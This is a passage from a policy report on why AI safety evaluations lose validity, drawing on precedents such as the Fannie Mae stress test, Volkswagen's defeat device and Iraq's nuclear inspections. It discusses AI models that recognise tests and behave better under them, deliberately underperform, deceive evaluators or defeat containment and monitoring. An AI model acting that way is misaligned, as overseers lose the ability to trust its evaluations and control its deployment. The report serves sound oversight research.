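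Chiodo and Edwards also distrust the rules on publication. Amodei would let the evaluators publish their findings, but Anthropic could redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. It could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that a company which reserves the right to redact at the outset has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Anthropic's heavy redaction of METR's October assessment partly supports Edwards's view. But METR could at least tell readers about the redaction, which a company's own report might not have mentioned.

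Anthropic's choice of partner gave the critics something more specific to object to. On 18 September it announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide embedded evaluators, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. NPR reports that Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, under which it promotes Anthropic's tools to companies. On the same day as the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". One of their minimum conditions was that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture appears not to meet that condition.

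In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. Until there are, embedded evaluators will negotiate their access with the company they are judging, much as outside evaluators do now.

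Better access would not solve every problem with the tests either. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not think it is being watched. Steinhardt of Transluce objects that sampling reveals problems only after they have happened.

### Evaluations described as standards

Abdu and Jacobs blame part of the problem on language. A technical standard is ordinarily a procedure that experts have agreed on and a recognised body has approved, and an evaluation checks whether a product conforms to it. Abdu and Jacobs argue that companies and officials talk about AI evaluations as though they were standards, although nobody has gone through the process of agreeing on them. In June 2025, for instance, the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave evaluations a central place in its work.

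Abdu and Jacobs argue that this language gives companies two advantages. It gives a benchmark that a company wrote for its own purposes the authority of a procedure that many parties negotiated. It also makes the company look like an expert on whatever the benchmark is about. They cite OpenAI's claims to lead on child safety, bias and elections, subjects that many people outside the industry know more about.

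Abdu and Jacobs also discuss Amodei's testimony to the US Senate, in which he compared AI with aircraft and cars and said that the science of testing AI was in its infancy. They read this as a way to postpone regulation and keep industry expertise at the centre. But his claim about the science was true, even if it served his company's interests, and he called for funding to make a testing regime effective.

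The essay is an interpretation of speeches, policy documents and company web pages, and it does not measure how officials understand the tests they rely on. Turning evaluations into real standards might not help either, since a standard can keep an outdated test in force. Still, the argument helps to explain why regulators accept weak results, because people who hear that a model has met a standard will assume that somebody has checked the standard.

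### The developers' reply

Developers can answer, with good evidence, that they are open about the limits of their tests and abandon the bad ones themselves. OpenAI published the audit that discredited SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create. AI companies told NPR that the science of evaluation is far from sufficient to ensure that their systems behave as people intend. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written publicly that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. A company trying to deceive people would be unlikely to tolerate such statements.

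Publishing a test's limits is a weak defense against the charge that developers pass off capability as safety, because readers often ignore those limits. Ren and colleagues describe BBQ Disambiguated, a set of questions about social bias that its creators presented as a contrast to their real test. Its scores correlated with capability at 0.77, yet Google DeepMind reported it as a measure of safety. Developers could answer the charge better by publishing each safety benchmark's correlation with capability, as Ren and colleagues recommend.

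OpenAI had a commercial reason to retire SWE-bench Verified, which measured programming ability and was no longer much use for showing that one model was better than another. A developer has no such reason to drop a safety test that makes its models look good, so the retirement does not show that a developer would do so. Withdrawing a safety test that its models were passing would be a better sign of a developer's good faith.

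Disclosing limits does not answer the charge of selective reporting either, because the developer also chooses which limits to disclose. Amodei concedes this and proposes embedded evaluators with the right to publish. That would be a substantial answer if the evaluators could reveal which tests the company ran but did not report, and if that list were not redacted.

The charge of audit-washing is about the conditions of outside checks, which developers largely control. They could answer it by giving evaluators more time and secure access, and by accepting evaluators they did not choose. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio a quarter of the time that AEF-1 describes as often necessary, but in the end gave it a fifth of it. Readers know this because SecureBio disclosed it.

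## Earlier cases of tests that were passed while the risk was missed

Financial supervisors, car regulators, nuclear inspectors and forensic laboratories have all relied on tests that gave reassuring results while missing the risk. Some lost their validity over time, and others were too narrow from the start.

| Case | What the rule fixed | Main fault | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | A statistical model and its parameters | Ageing | Insolvency |
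| European laboratory test of cars' CO2 | A driving cycle and laboratory conditions | Ageing | Drivers' fuel records |
| Volkswagen's diesel cars | Laboratory tests of exhaust gases | Fraud | Measurements on the road |
| Nuclear inspections in Iraq | Checks on declared material | Too narrow | Inspections after a war |
| New York City's hiring audits | A comparison of selection rates | Too narrow | Researchers looking for the audits |
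| Audits of DNA software | A loosely worded list of topics | Too narrow | Researchers comparing audits with the standard's aims |

### A stress test with frozen parameters

By mid-2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home mortgages. In 1992 Congress had created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise them and told it to set their capital requirement using a stress test, which estimates how much a company would lose in a bad economy. The companies would then have to hold enough capital to absorb that loss. OFHEO did not issue the rule until 2001 and applied it from the third quarter of 2002.

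The test first used a model to predict how many borrowers would default or repay early. The model's inputs included the loan's age, the loan's size relative to the value of the house, and the chance that the borrower now owed more than the house was worth. OFHEO ran the companies' existing mortgages through the model for ten hypothetical years in which interest rates moved sharply and house prices moved as they had in Texas and its neighbours from 1984 to 1993. The companies had to hold enough capital to cover the losses, plus 30% for other risks.

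Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In 2002 three prominent economists, writing in the series Fannie Mae Papers, concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting the standard was "effectively zero". On 6 September 2008 the government deemed both companies insolvent and took control of them. They eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

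In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Frame, Gerardi and Willen reconstructed the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about 75% of the companies' business. OFHEO estimated the model's parameters from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated them. In data from before 2000, a borrower whose loan exceeded 90% of the house's value was about four times as likely to default as one whose loan was under 60%, but in data from 2001 to 2008 the ratio was 16. At the end of 2007, the model forecast a two-year default rate of about 0.5%, while the actual rate was about 2%.

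Frame and colleagues then examined what the test would have shown if it had been kept up to date. They re-estimated the model every quarter using only the data available at the time. In another version, they added credit scores, loan documentation, unemployment and county-level house prices. The table compares the results with the 0.45% capital requirement that the law set for loan guarantees regardless of the test.

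| Version of the test | First quarter in which estimated losses exceeded 0.45% | Estimated losses when the government took over |
|---|---|---|
| As OFHEO published it | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Same model, re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with added variables | Second quarter of 2007 | 3.7% |

The published test first gave a warning in the quarter in which the companies failed. Routine maintenance would have produced the warning three quarters earlier, and better variables five quarters earlier. Most of the benefit of the added variables came from unemployment and local house prices. Credit scores and documentation, which popular accounts of the crisis emphasize, made little difference to the forecasts.

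The test had other faults besides ageing. OFHEO's bad scenario had house prices rising by 2% over the first ten quarters, when new loans are most likely to default, and then falling by 11% from their peak. The real fall was about 18%. With the real path of prices, the best version of the test would have shown a problem in 2006. The test also left out loans that the companies had yet to make, so even the best version showed the companies as sound until shortly before the crash. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007.

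Frame and colleagues had the benefit of hindsight, since they knew which variables to try, and they could not reproduce the whole capital requirement. They also doubt that an earlier warning would have been painless, because the companies would have had to raise a great deal of capital quickly or lend less, which might have made the crisis worse.

Frame and colleagues give both legal and political reasons for OFHEO's inaction. The 1992 law required OFHEO to consult the public on the test and to specify it in enough detail for anyone to apply it. OFHEO responded by publishing every equation and parameter, so any material change required another consultation. It made some technical amendments in December 2006 but left the parameters unchanged. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year. Frame and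 colleagues infer from this that staff would have hesitated to make changes that hurt the companies.

Frame and colleagues argue that full disclosure turned the test into "a compliance exercise" and let the companies take risks that the model did not capture. But disclosure also allowed them to rebuild the test and find its flaws, which outsiders could not do with the US government's classified AI benchmark. A supervisor can publish a test and still keep it up to date, provided the test is easy to revise.

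Regulators never repaired this test because they suspended the capital requirement when the government took over. The Federal Reserve made stress tests annual for the largest banks from 2010.

### The laboratory and the road

European regulators measured a new car's CO2 emissions by running it on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed sequence of speeds, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). They last amended the procedure in the 1990s, but the use of its results changed. In 2009 the EU set mandatory CO2 limits for manufacturers' fleets, with penalties, and many governments also based car taxes on the official figures. Official emissions had been falling by about 1% a year, and the rate then rose to about 3%. Manufacturers met the 2015 target two years early.

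Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, compared official figures with fuel use on the road for about 1.3 million cars in eight countries, using 15 sources that included fuel cards, magazine tests and a website where drivers log their fuel purchases. Cars emitted about 8% more CO2 on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and 39% more in 2017. Official emissions fell from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre over that period, but Tietge and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell only from 182 to 163. By that estimate, more than 60% of the official improvement did not occur on the road.

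Some of the gap existed from the start because laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off. Most of the growth came from manufacturers getting better at the test. They submitted lower values for air and rolling resistance than independent laboratories found, and they exploited the tolerances in the procedure. The gap tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model. It stopped growing after 2015, possibly because manufacturers had run out of ways to lower their test results, though Tietge and colleagues offer several other explanations, such as falling sales of diesel cars.

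Much of this was legal, and it shows that a test can become less valid even if the risk stays the same. The manufacturers adapted to the test because they had to pass it, much as developers may train models on the tasks in a benchmark. Those that reported realistic values were at a disadvantage because they had to spend more to reach the same target.

#### Volkswagen

Volkswagen committed fraud to hide its diesel cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Software in the cars recognised a laboratory test, for example because the steering wheel did not move, and ran the emission controls fully only then. In the earlier formula, the recognition rate *d* was close to 1, so a stricter laboratory limit would have caught nothing.

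Engineers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured emissions from diesel cars on American roads. In 2014 they reported that two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, although both models had passed laboratory tests. Regulators refused to approve the company's 2016 models until it explained the difference. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software that detected emissions tests and fully turned on the emissions controls only during them.

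The software resembles evaluation awareness in an AI model, except that engineers wrote it on purpose and investigators could eventually find it in the code. A language model can behave differently under test without anyone having programmed it to, and nobody can yet reliably detect such a rule by reading the model's parameters.

#### The second laboratory test

According to Clean Energy Wire (2024), regulators updated the standard test after the scandal. The new test cycle, the WLTP, was introduced in September 2017 and applied to all new cars a year later. Since September 2019, most new cars have also had to pass an on-road test for nitrogen oxides, although the rules at first let them emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

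The new test cycle was closer to real driving, but its gap has grown too. ICCT (2024), which relied on drivers' own records, found that the gap rose from about 8% in 2018 to 14.1% in 2022. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*, used fuel meters built into about 8 million cars and found a smaller rise, from 18% for cars registered in 2021 to 19% for those registered in 2023. These percentages exclude plug-in hybrids, which they analysed separately. The size of the gap depends heavily on data and method. For 2021, the Commission found a gap of 23.7% for petrol cars and 18.1% for diesel, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*.

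Plug-in hybrids are a far worse case. Those registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official value, mainly because the test assumes that owners drive on electricity much more than they do. As in Bean and colleagues' experiment on medical advice, the test did not reflect how people use the machine. The EU plans to correct the assumption in 2027. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reports that carmakers want the correction cancelled, and that the campaign group Transport and Environment puts the ratio of actual to official emissions for 2024 at six.

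The EU's more interesting fix was to measure the gap between laboratory and real-world fuel use. All new combustion and hybrid cars have had to carry fuel meters since 2021, and the Commission must by law use their data to check whether laboratory values remain representative. The latest dataset covers 9.9 million cars and vans, according to the European Environment Agency. Regulators now at least learn that the test is becoming less representative while it is still in force.

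### Inspecting what a state declares

Nuclear safeguards are the closest precedent for a treaty duty to test AI. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, a state declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. Inspectors measure the material, check seals and cameras, and compare their findings with the state's records. They aim to notice in time if anyone diverts enough material for a bomb, which the IAEA takes to be 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

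Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. In the 1980s inspectors visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and correctly found that the declared nuclear material had not been diverted. Over the same years Iraq built a secret uranium enrichment programme with thousands of staff. It relied mainly on electromagnetic separation, a method from the Second World War that most experts considered obsolete. Some of the work went on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors did not routinely enter.

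Inspectors correctly assessed the nuclear material Iraq had declared, and governments took the result as reassurance about Iraq as a whole. Routine inspections were based on the assumption that a country would get its bomb material by diverting it from civil plants, which became less safe as more countries learned to enrich uranium. But the test was too narrow from the start, because inspectors had never had a reliable way to find a concealed plant, and no one could have tracked that gap as a percentage.

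The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement covered all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not, and allowed the agency to ask for special inspections at other locations. Routine inspections still narrowed to what was easy to verify, more because of practice than because of the agreement's wording.

The programme came to light after Iraq's defeat in 1991, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider access than any treaty had. Helped by a defector's account, they found the enrichment equipment that summer and photographed lorries carrying it away. They also learned that in 1990 Iraq had begun a crash plan to extract bomb material from its declared reactor fuel before an inspection could reveal the loss. Routine inspections were therefore too infrequent even for the danger they were designed to catch, the diversion of declared material.

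Repairing the safeguards took six years. In 1992 the IAEA's board reaffirmed the right to special inspections, but North Korea refused one the following year, and the agency could only report the refusal to the Security Council. In May 1997 the board approved a model Additional Protocol. States that adopt it must declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at a day's notice or less, and can wipe surfaces to test for microscopic traces of enriched uranium. This sampling addresses Iraq's form of evasion because it is harder for a state to remove every particle than to hide a plant.

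The protocol binds only states that agree to it. More than 140 now have one in force, but a state with something to hide has the least reason to sign, and Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021. (How negotiators might update a treaty's technical annexes without reopening the treaty is a separate matter.)

The IAEA also changed its conclusions, and their wording now shows how far the evidence goes. For a state with only the older agreement, the agency concludes that the *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It concludes that *all* nuclear material did so only for states that have a protocol in force and where it has found no sign of undeclared activity.

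### Audits of algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or filters job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

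The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool with a poor result. The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool picks good candidates, since a program that chose applicants at random would score close to 1 for every group. The audit leaves out age and disability. The calculation measures the same thing today as it did in 2023, so these limits don't come from the test ageing.

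Local Law 144 also gives employers wide discretion over whether it applies to them, since it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. Researchers looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. They could not say how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer may have had no such tool or may have decided that its tool fell outside the definition. Outsiders therefore cannot tell compliance from evasion, however good the required test is.

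#### DNA software

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota et al., 2026) examines a clearer case of tests that satisfy a standard without doing what its writers intended. Forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to interpret DNA from crime scenes, particularly mixtures from several people. The software produces a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to it than if someone else did. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say laboratories have used it in over 690,000 cases.

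Each laboratory must validate the software before using it in casework. ASB 018, a 2020 standard from an American forensic science body, describes how to do this. The standard's stated purpose includes finding the system's limitations, which an accompanying factsheet explains as the range of DNA samples for which the software works. In two federal cases, judges excluded results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated.

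Jin and colleagues found five validation reports in a public repository, all on STRmix, and checked them against every requirement. All five could count as compliant, and none used the failures it had observed to rule out any type of sample. Several of the weaknesses would be familiar to anyone who evaluates AI models:

- Analysts have to tell the software how many people contributed to a sample. Two laboratories gave it the true number, which nobody knows in a real case. In another laboratory's report, analysts had underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person samples.
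- One laboratory tested the consistency of results on four-person mixtures with a single sample. The standard demands "sufficient" studies but doesn't say how many that is.
- One report found false negative rates of up to 16% and concluded that the software had performed as expected, without having said beforehand what it expected.
- Signs in several reports suggest that the software's developer had carried out some or all of the validation.

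Jin and colleagues attribute these gaps to the standard's wording. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and to "consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors, and a laboratory can do both without measuring how analysts' mistakes affect accuracy. It also mentions predetermined specifications but never requires anyone to write them down.

Three of the five reports predate the standard, and only one claims to follow it. A standard that existing practice already met could not have improved that practice much, but it could give the practice authority. In one federal case, the court treated compliance with forensic standards as a reason to admit the evidence. Jin and colleagues connect this to audit-washing.

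Jin and colleagues deliberately chose the most permissive reading of each requirement, so their study shows what the standard allows, and a strict inspector might have failed some of the reports. They examined only five reports, although 91 American laboratories use STRmix, and two members of the team often testify as experts in cases that involve such software. The study shows that a compliant audit would not necessarily reveal wrong answers from STRmix in court, but it doesn't show that STRmix gives any.

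### Looking for AI's road test

The gap in car emissions was the easiest of these gaps to find. Anyone who records fuel and mileage can measure a car's real consumption and compare it directly with the official figure. Drivers had no stake in the result and did not need the manufacturer's permission. By 2012 the ICCT had records on 28,000 cars and could show that the gap was growing every year.

The problem was visible, but the repair was slow, and the new cycle arrived only in 2017. Problems that stay hidden are worse. Forensic laboratories never learn who actually contributed to most crime-scene samples, so a bad validation could go unnoticed indefinitely. Mortgage defaults were visible every quarter, but OFHEO's model was only slightly too optimistic from 2002 to 2006, and its errors became large only when it was too late to use them.

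Developers of frontier AI have a partial equivalent of the road test for common harms: they can sample how people use a released model and count the wrong answers, the successful jailbreaks and the agents that exceeded their instructions. Studies with human participants, such as the one by Bean and colleagues, also measure something closer to real use. The break-in at Hugging Face accidentally served as a similar test, and it led OpenAI to build a test for such behaviour.

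Real use also lacks the cues that mark a test, an advantage that helped catch Volkswagen. A model that behaves well only when it suspects an evaluation should behave worse in ordinary use, and a large enough sample would show this unless the bad behaviour is very rare.

The first problem with comparing cars to AI is who holds the data. Drivers own their fuel receipts, but developers own the logs, and privacy law and trade secrets give them reasons not to share. A model that people download and run on their own computers may leave no logs. A law could require developers to share the logs they have, as European law requires carmakers to hand over data from fuel meters, although much of that data still passes through the companies whose test results it is used to check.

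Checking tests against real-world data would also be too slow for AI. When Díaz and colleagues published their analysis in June 2026, the newest meter data they could use came from cars registered in 2023. That delay is tolerable for cars, which stay on the road for years. An AI developer would have replaced its model several times by then, so the regulator would learn how well the tests had predicted the behaviour of a product that few people still used.

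Tests for the gravest AI risks can't be checked against real-world outcomes, because nobody can wait to see whether a model that passed helps someone make a biological weapon. Nuclear safeguards are a better comparison for these risks, because the IAEA doesn't measure its success by counting bombs. It looks for traces that a secret programme would leave, and it insists on access to places that a state did not choose to show. The equivalent in AI would be to look for signs of dangerous ability or concealment that appear well before any disaster, and to have access to unreleased models and test results that a developer has not declared.

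That comparison is also weak, because enriched uranium is a physical substance, inspectors know how many kilograms make a bomb, and they can interpret a uranium particle found on a wall the same way in every country. Nobody has defined an equivalent threshold for dangerous AI capability, and a model can be copied in minutes.

This section covers only tests that failed and whose failure somebody noticed. These cases cannot be used to estimate how often official tests fail, because that would also require counting the tests that stayed valid for decades and the failures nobody has discovered. Failures were easiest to notice where ordinary people could measure the outcome themselves, so the section probably understates how often tests fail in fields where people cannot do so.

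## Requiring proof that a test is still valid

Since nobody can check a bioweapons test against outcomes, anyone who relies on one needs another reason to believe it works. Most testing duties don't require the developer to provide that reason. A regulator who suspects that a test is invalid has to prove it, usually with less access to the model than the developer has.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes reversing this burden. A developer that offers evaluations as evidence of safety would have to list the assumptions behind its argument and justify each one, or stop development. Barnett and Thiergart wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival.

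### The assumptions behind a pass

Developers who test an existing model for danger follow roughly the same routine. They think of ways the model could cause harm, design simpler tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, they withhold it or deal with the risk first. If it fails, they conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability. That conclusion depends on three assumptions:

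- Comprehensive threat modelling: the developer has thought of every way in which the model could cause the harm.
- Proxy task validity: a model that fails the stand-in task, or proxy, cannot do the dangerous one.
- Adequate elicitation: the testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

A proxy's validity depends on whether the real attack requires the skill it measures. A valid proxy can be much easier than the attack, so a model that succeeds at it may still be harmless. Suppose the proxy for breaking into a company's network is writing code that exploits a software flaw. If the model could instead get in by persuading an employee to reveal a password, its failure on the proxy is weak evidence of safety.

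Barnett and Thiergart think these assumptions may be justifiable where the danger is misuse by people. Evaluators then need to think of every attack a malicious person could find, which is difficult but possible, though harder if the attacker is a well-funded state. Evaluators can also elicit more from the model than attackers can by fine-tuning and testing a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access.

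A model that acts harmfully on its own is a much harder case because there is no human attacker to compare it with. The model might notice a route to harm that no person has considered, or succeed without the skills the proxies measure. It might also deliberately underperform. Barnett and Thiergart say it is unclear how anyone could justify claiming that the proxies are valid or that elicitation is complete for this kind of risk.

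Developers also use tests to predict the dangers of models they have not built yet. They look for precursors, lesser abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous one, and plan to pause when a model shows them. Using tests this way requires seven more assumptions.

| Assumption about future models | Can developers justify it, according to Barnett and Thiergart? |
|---|---|
| They have considered every threat that the next models could pose | Perhaps eventually for misuse; not for autonomous AI |
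| The proxy tasks measure the precursor abilities | As hard as for existing models |
| A model must acquire the precursor before the dangerous ability | Not rigorously at present |
| Testers draw out the full precursor ability | As hard as for existing models |
| There is a large enough gap in training compute between the precursor and the danger | Not robustly |
| They track everything that makes models more capable | Perhaps, especially if the law requires honest reporting |
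| Their forecasts are accurate | Not yet, because nobody has a track record |

The assumption about the compute gap is that a test will catch the precursor before the dangerous ability appears. Suppose a developer tests its model each time training compute doubles, at 1, 2 and 4 units. A precursor appears at 1.1 units and the dangerous ability at 1.8. The test at 1 unit finds nothing, and the model is already dangerous by the test at 2 units. A developer can be sure of catching the precursor in time only if the dangerous ability needs at least twice as much compute as the precursor. Nobody can measure that ratio in advance, and the two abilities might even appear together.

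### Publication, review and a halt

Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish their assumptions and justifications, except where publication would itself be dangerous, for example by alerting attackers to a new method. Independent experts would then review them. Regulators could forbid further development, and certain deployments, if the tests showed a high enough probability of danger, if the developer supplied no list of assumptions, or if the reviewers found its justifications inadequate. For high-risk systems, the reviewers would have to judge that the assumptions hold "with very high probability".

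Developers would keep testing even when they could not justify a test's assumptions, since the test can still reveal danger. But they would not be allowed to present a pass as evidence of safety.

The proposal would make hollow compliance harder because a test that stops working breaks one of the declared assumptions. A model that recognises the test undermines the claim of adequate elicitation, and a newly discovered danger undermines the claim of comprehensive threat modelling. Reviewers could challenge these specific claims, for instance by asking whether anyone has obtained a higher score from the model since the developer tested it.

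Even if each assumption is true with "very high probability", the chance that all of them are true can be much lower. If the three assumptions for existing models each have an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 86%. In the earlier example, where one model in five is dangerous, a 14% chance that the good test cannot tell dangerous models from safe ones would raise the chance that a model that passes is dangerous from 2.6% to 5.5%. For all ten assumptions, the same calculation gives about a 60% chance that every one is true.

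### Whether the rule would be a ban

Barnett and Thiergart call their proposal a practical measure to increase transparency, but they concede that developers cannot now justify many of the assumptions. A regulator who applied the rule strictly would therefore have to halt work on any high-risk model whose developer relied on evaluations to show that it was safe from autonomous harm. At the frontier, that would be a ban until the science improved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has campaigned for an international halt to frontier AI development, so critics may suspect that a ban is the aim.

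The halt would have the same effect as a ban, because AI developers don't know what would justify a claim of full elicitation, and Barnett and Thiergart set no standard for it. Defenders could reply that the halt would end as soon as the evidence arrived, and that nobody calls it a ban when a drug company must wait for trials before selling a medicine. But drug companies know what kind of trial will satisfy the regulator.

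Defenders could also point out that the rule need not cover every model. If a weak model fails even easy tasks, its developer has a fairly good case that it is safe, at least from misuse. Exempting such models would spare most of the industry, but not the companies the rule mainly targets.

A more useful reply is that a developer can stop arguing that its model is incapable. Once OpenAI had restricted GPT-6 Astra's most dangerous cyber abilities, its case for release no longer depended on Astra failing a hacking test. For autonomy, a developer could likewise assume the worst about a model and base its case on containment and monitoring. It would still need evidence, because a capable model might defeat these safeguards, but testing a safeguard by attacking it is easier than proving that a model lacks an ability.

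Finally, defenders could accept that the rule amounts to a ban. They might say that stopping is the right response if nobody can show that a model is safe, and that the rule only reveals existing ignorance. Whether this persuades someone depends mainly on the loss ratio they would use in Kaur's rule. They may reasonably continue on weak evidence if they put the ratio at 5, but should not if they put it at 10,000. The argument's appeal also depends on whether developers in other countries would stop, which Barnett and Thiergart do not discuss.

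In practice, the rule might be too lenient. If rejecting a justification would halt a company's main project, reviewers would be under great pressure to accept whatever they received. Companies would learn which phrases passed, and the justifications could become as hollow as the tests, much as forensic laboratories could satisfy their standard by "addressing" accuracy. Regulators could reduce the pressure by saying in advance what evidence would count and by attaching milder consequences to smaller faults. Requiring companies to list and publish their assumptions would be useful even if a rejection did not halt the project.

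### The validity standards in the EU Code

Companies that signed the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) have accepted a milder form of this burden. Appendix 3 requires them to show that their evaluations meet three criteria and that they have elicited the model's abilities properly. The glossary defines each term.

| Criterion | Meaning | Examples of evidence |
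|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is as accurate as possible within the test setting and free of flaws in method | Large samples, repeated runs, keeping test questions out of training data |
| External validity | The result can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test | A record of how the test differs from the real world |
| Reproducibility | Others can obtain the same result with the same data, code and conditions | Successful repetition by outsiders, or release of the materials to the AI Office |
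| Elicitation | Testers use at least state-of-the-art methods to draw out the model's abilities | Matching the skill of likely attackers and the tools of expected users |

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It can receive materials in confidence, so a developer can show that a test is reproducible without publishing the questions.

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a RAND working paper that predates the Code, includes the same three validity criteria. Its example of poor external validity is Meta's safety testing of Llama 3, which measured whether the model would comply with harmful requests. Users could download Llama 3 and cheaply remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it, so the result was a poor guide to the real risk. Paskov and colleagues also proposed a fourth criterion, portability, which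 would let other institutions easily run the same test on their own machines. They warned that fixed standards could do harm in such a fast-changing field, and wanted a panel of independent researchers to keep revising them.

The Code's elicitation rule is the most specific. Testers must get at least as much from the model as relevant attackers could, and must try to prevent it from deceiving them during the evaluation. Evaluation teams should have enough time. The Code gives 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, but SecureBio had four days with Astra.

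Reporting has lagged behind this rule. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared eight developers' public reports with the rule. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described elicitation methods, though OpenAI did not specify which methods it had used in which evaluations. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found no mention of such methods in reports from Meta, xAI or three Chinese companies. Some companies may have done more than they published, and not all eight had signed the Code.

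#### When a justification lapses

The Code, whose text appears with commentary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also requires signatories to send the AI Office a report before releasing a model. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. Signatories must update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined. The Code's examples of such grounds include developments that undermine the external validity of the evaluations.

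This comes close to *Declare and Justify*. Signatories must describe the harms they considered, explain their test methods and state their uncertainties. But each signatory judges for itself whether the risk is acceptable, whereas the reviewers Barnett and Thiergart propose could reject the argument. The public usually sees only a summary. The AI Office could look for tests that are no longer valid, which signatories have little reason to do, but the experts who chaired the drafting warned in July 2025 that "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier".

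One exemption in the Code could let signatories rely on a test that is no longer valid. A signatory need not hire outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin, on relevant light benchmarks. If both models score near the maximum, they will appear equal even if the new one is much more dangerous. The Code guards against this by requiring that the benchmarks be state of the art and that the signatory know of no differences that would materially increase the risk. Both protections depend on the signatory recognising that the benchmark is saturated.

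### Whether regulators may demand a worn-out test

EU law also limits what regulators can demand. Under the principle of proportionality, a measure must be suitable for its aim, necessary because nothing less burdensome would work as well, and balanced in its burdens and benefits. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) set out the results of AI Office workshops on how this principle applies to AI testing. Several of them work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

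Mougan and colleagues suggest that a suitable evaluation should be realistic, specific to the risk, scientifically rigorous and sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in a model's performance. A saturated test is not sensitive and gives officials little information, so it can hardly be suitable. Their reasoning seems to imply that the Commission is not entitled to require such a test, though they do not draw that conclusion. A developer could use this argument to refuse a pointless test, and the AI Office could use it to reject the same test as evidence.

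Mougan and colleagues leave little room for developers to go further and claim that officials may not demand any test for a risk if every such test is weak. They say that more demanding methods are appropriate when results are inconclusive or saturated, and that testing should continue until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. The precautionary principle, which is binding in EU law, supports this. Their reasoning therefore favours replacing a weak test over abandoning the duty, but it doesn't cover cases where no better test exists.

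They illustrate the approach with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws. HonestCyberEval is cheap and points the model to the code that contains a planted flaw. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work but harder to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws, is highly realistic and appears to cost the most to run. A regulator might begin with HonestCyberEval and demand the others only if it saw signs of higher risk.

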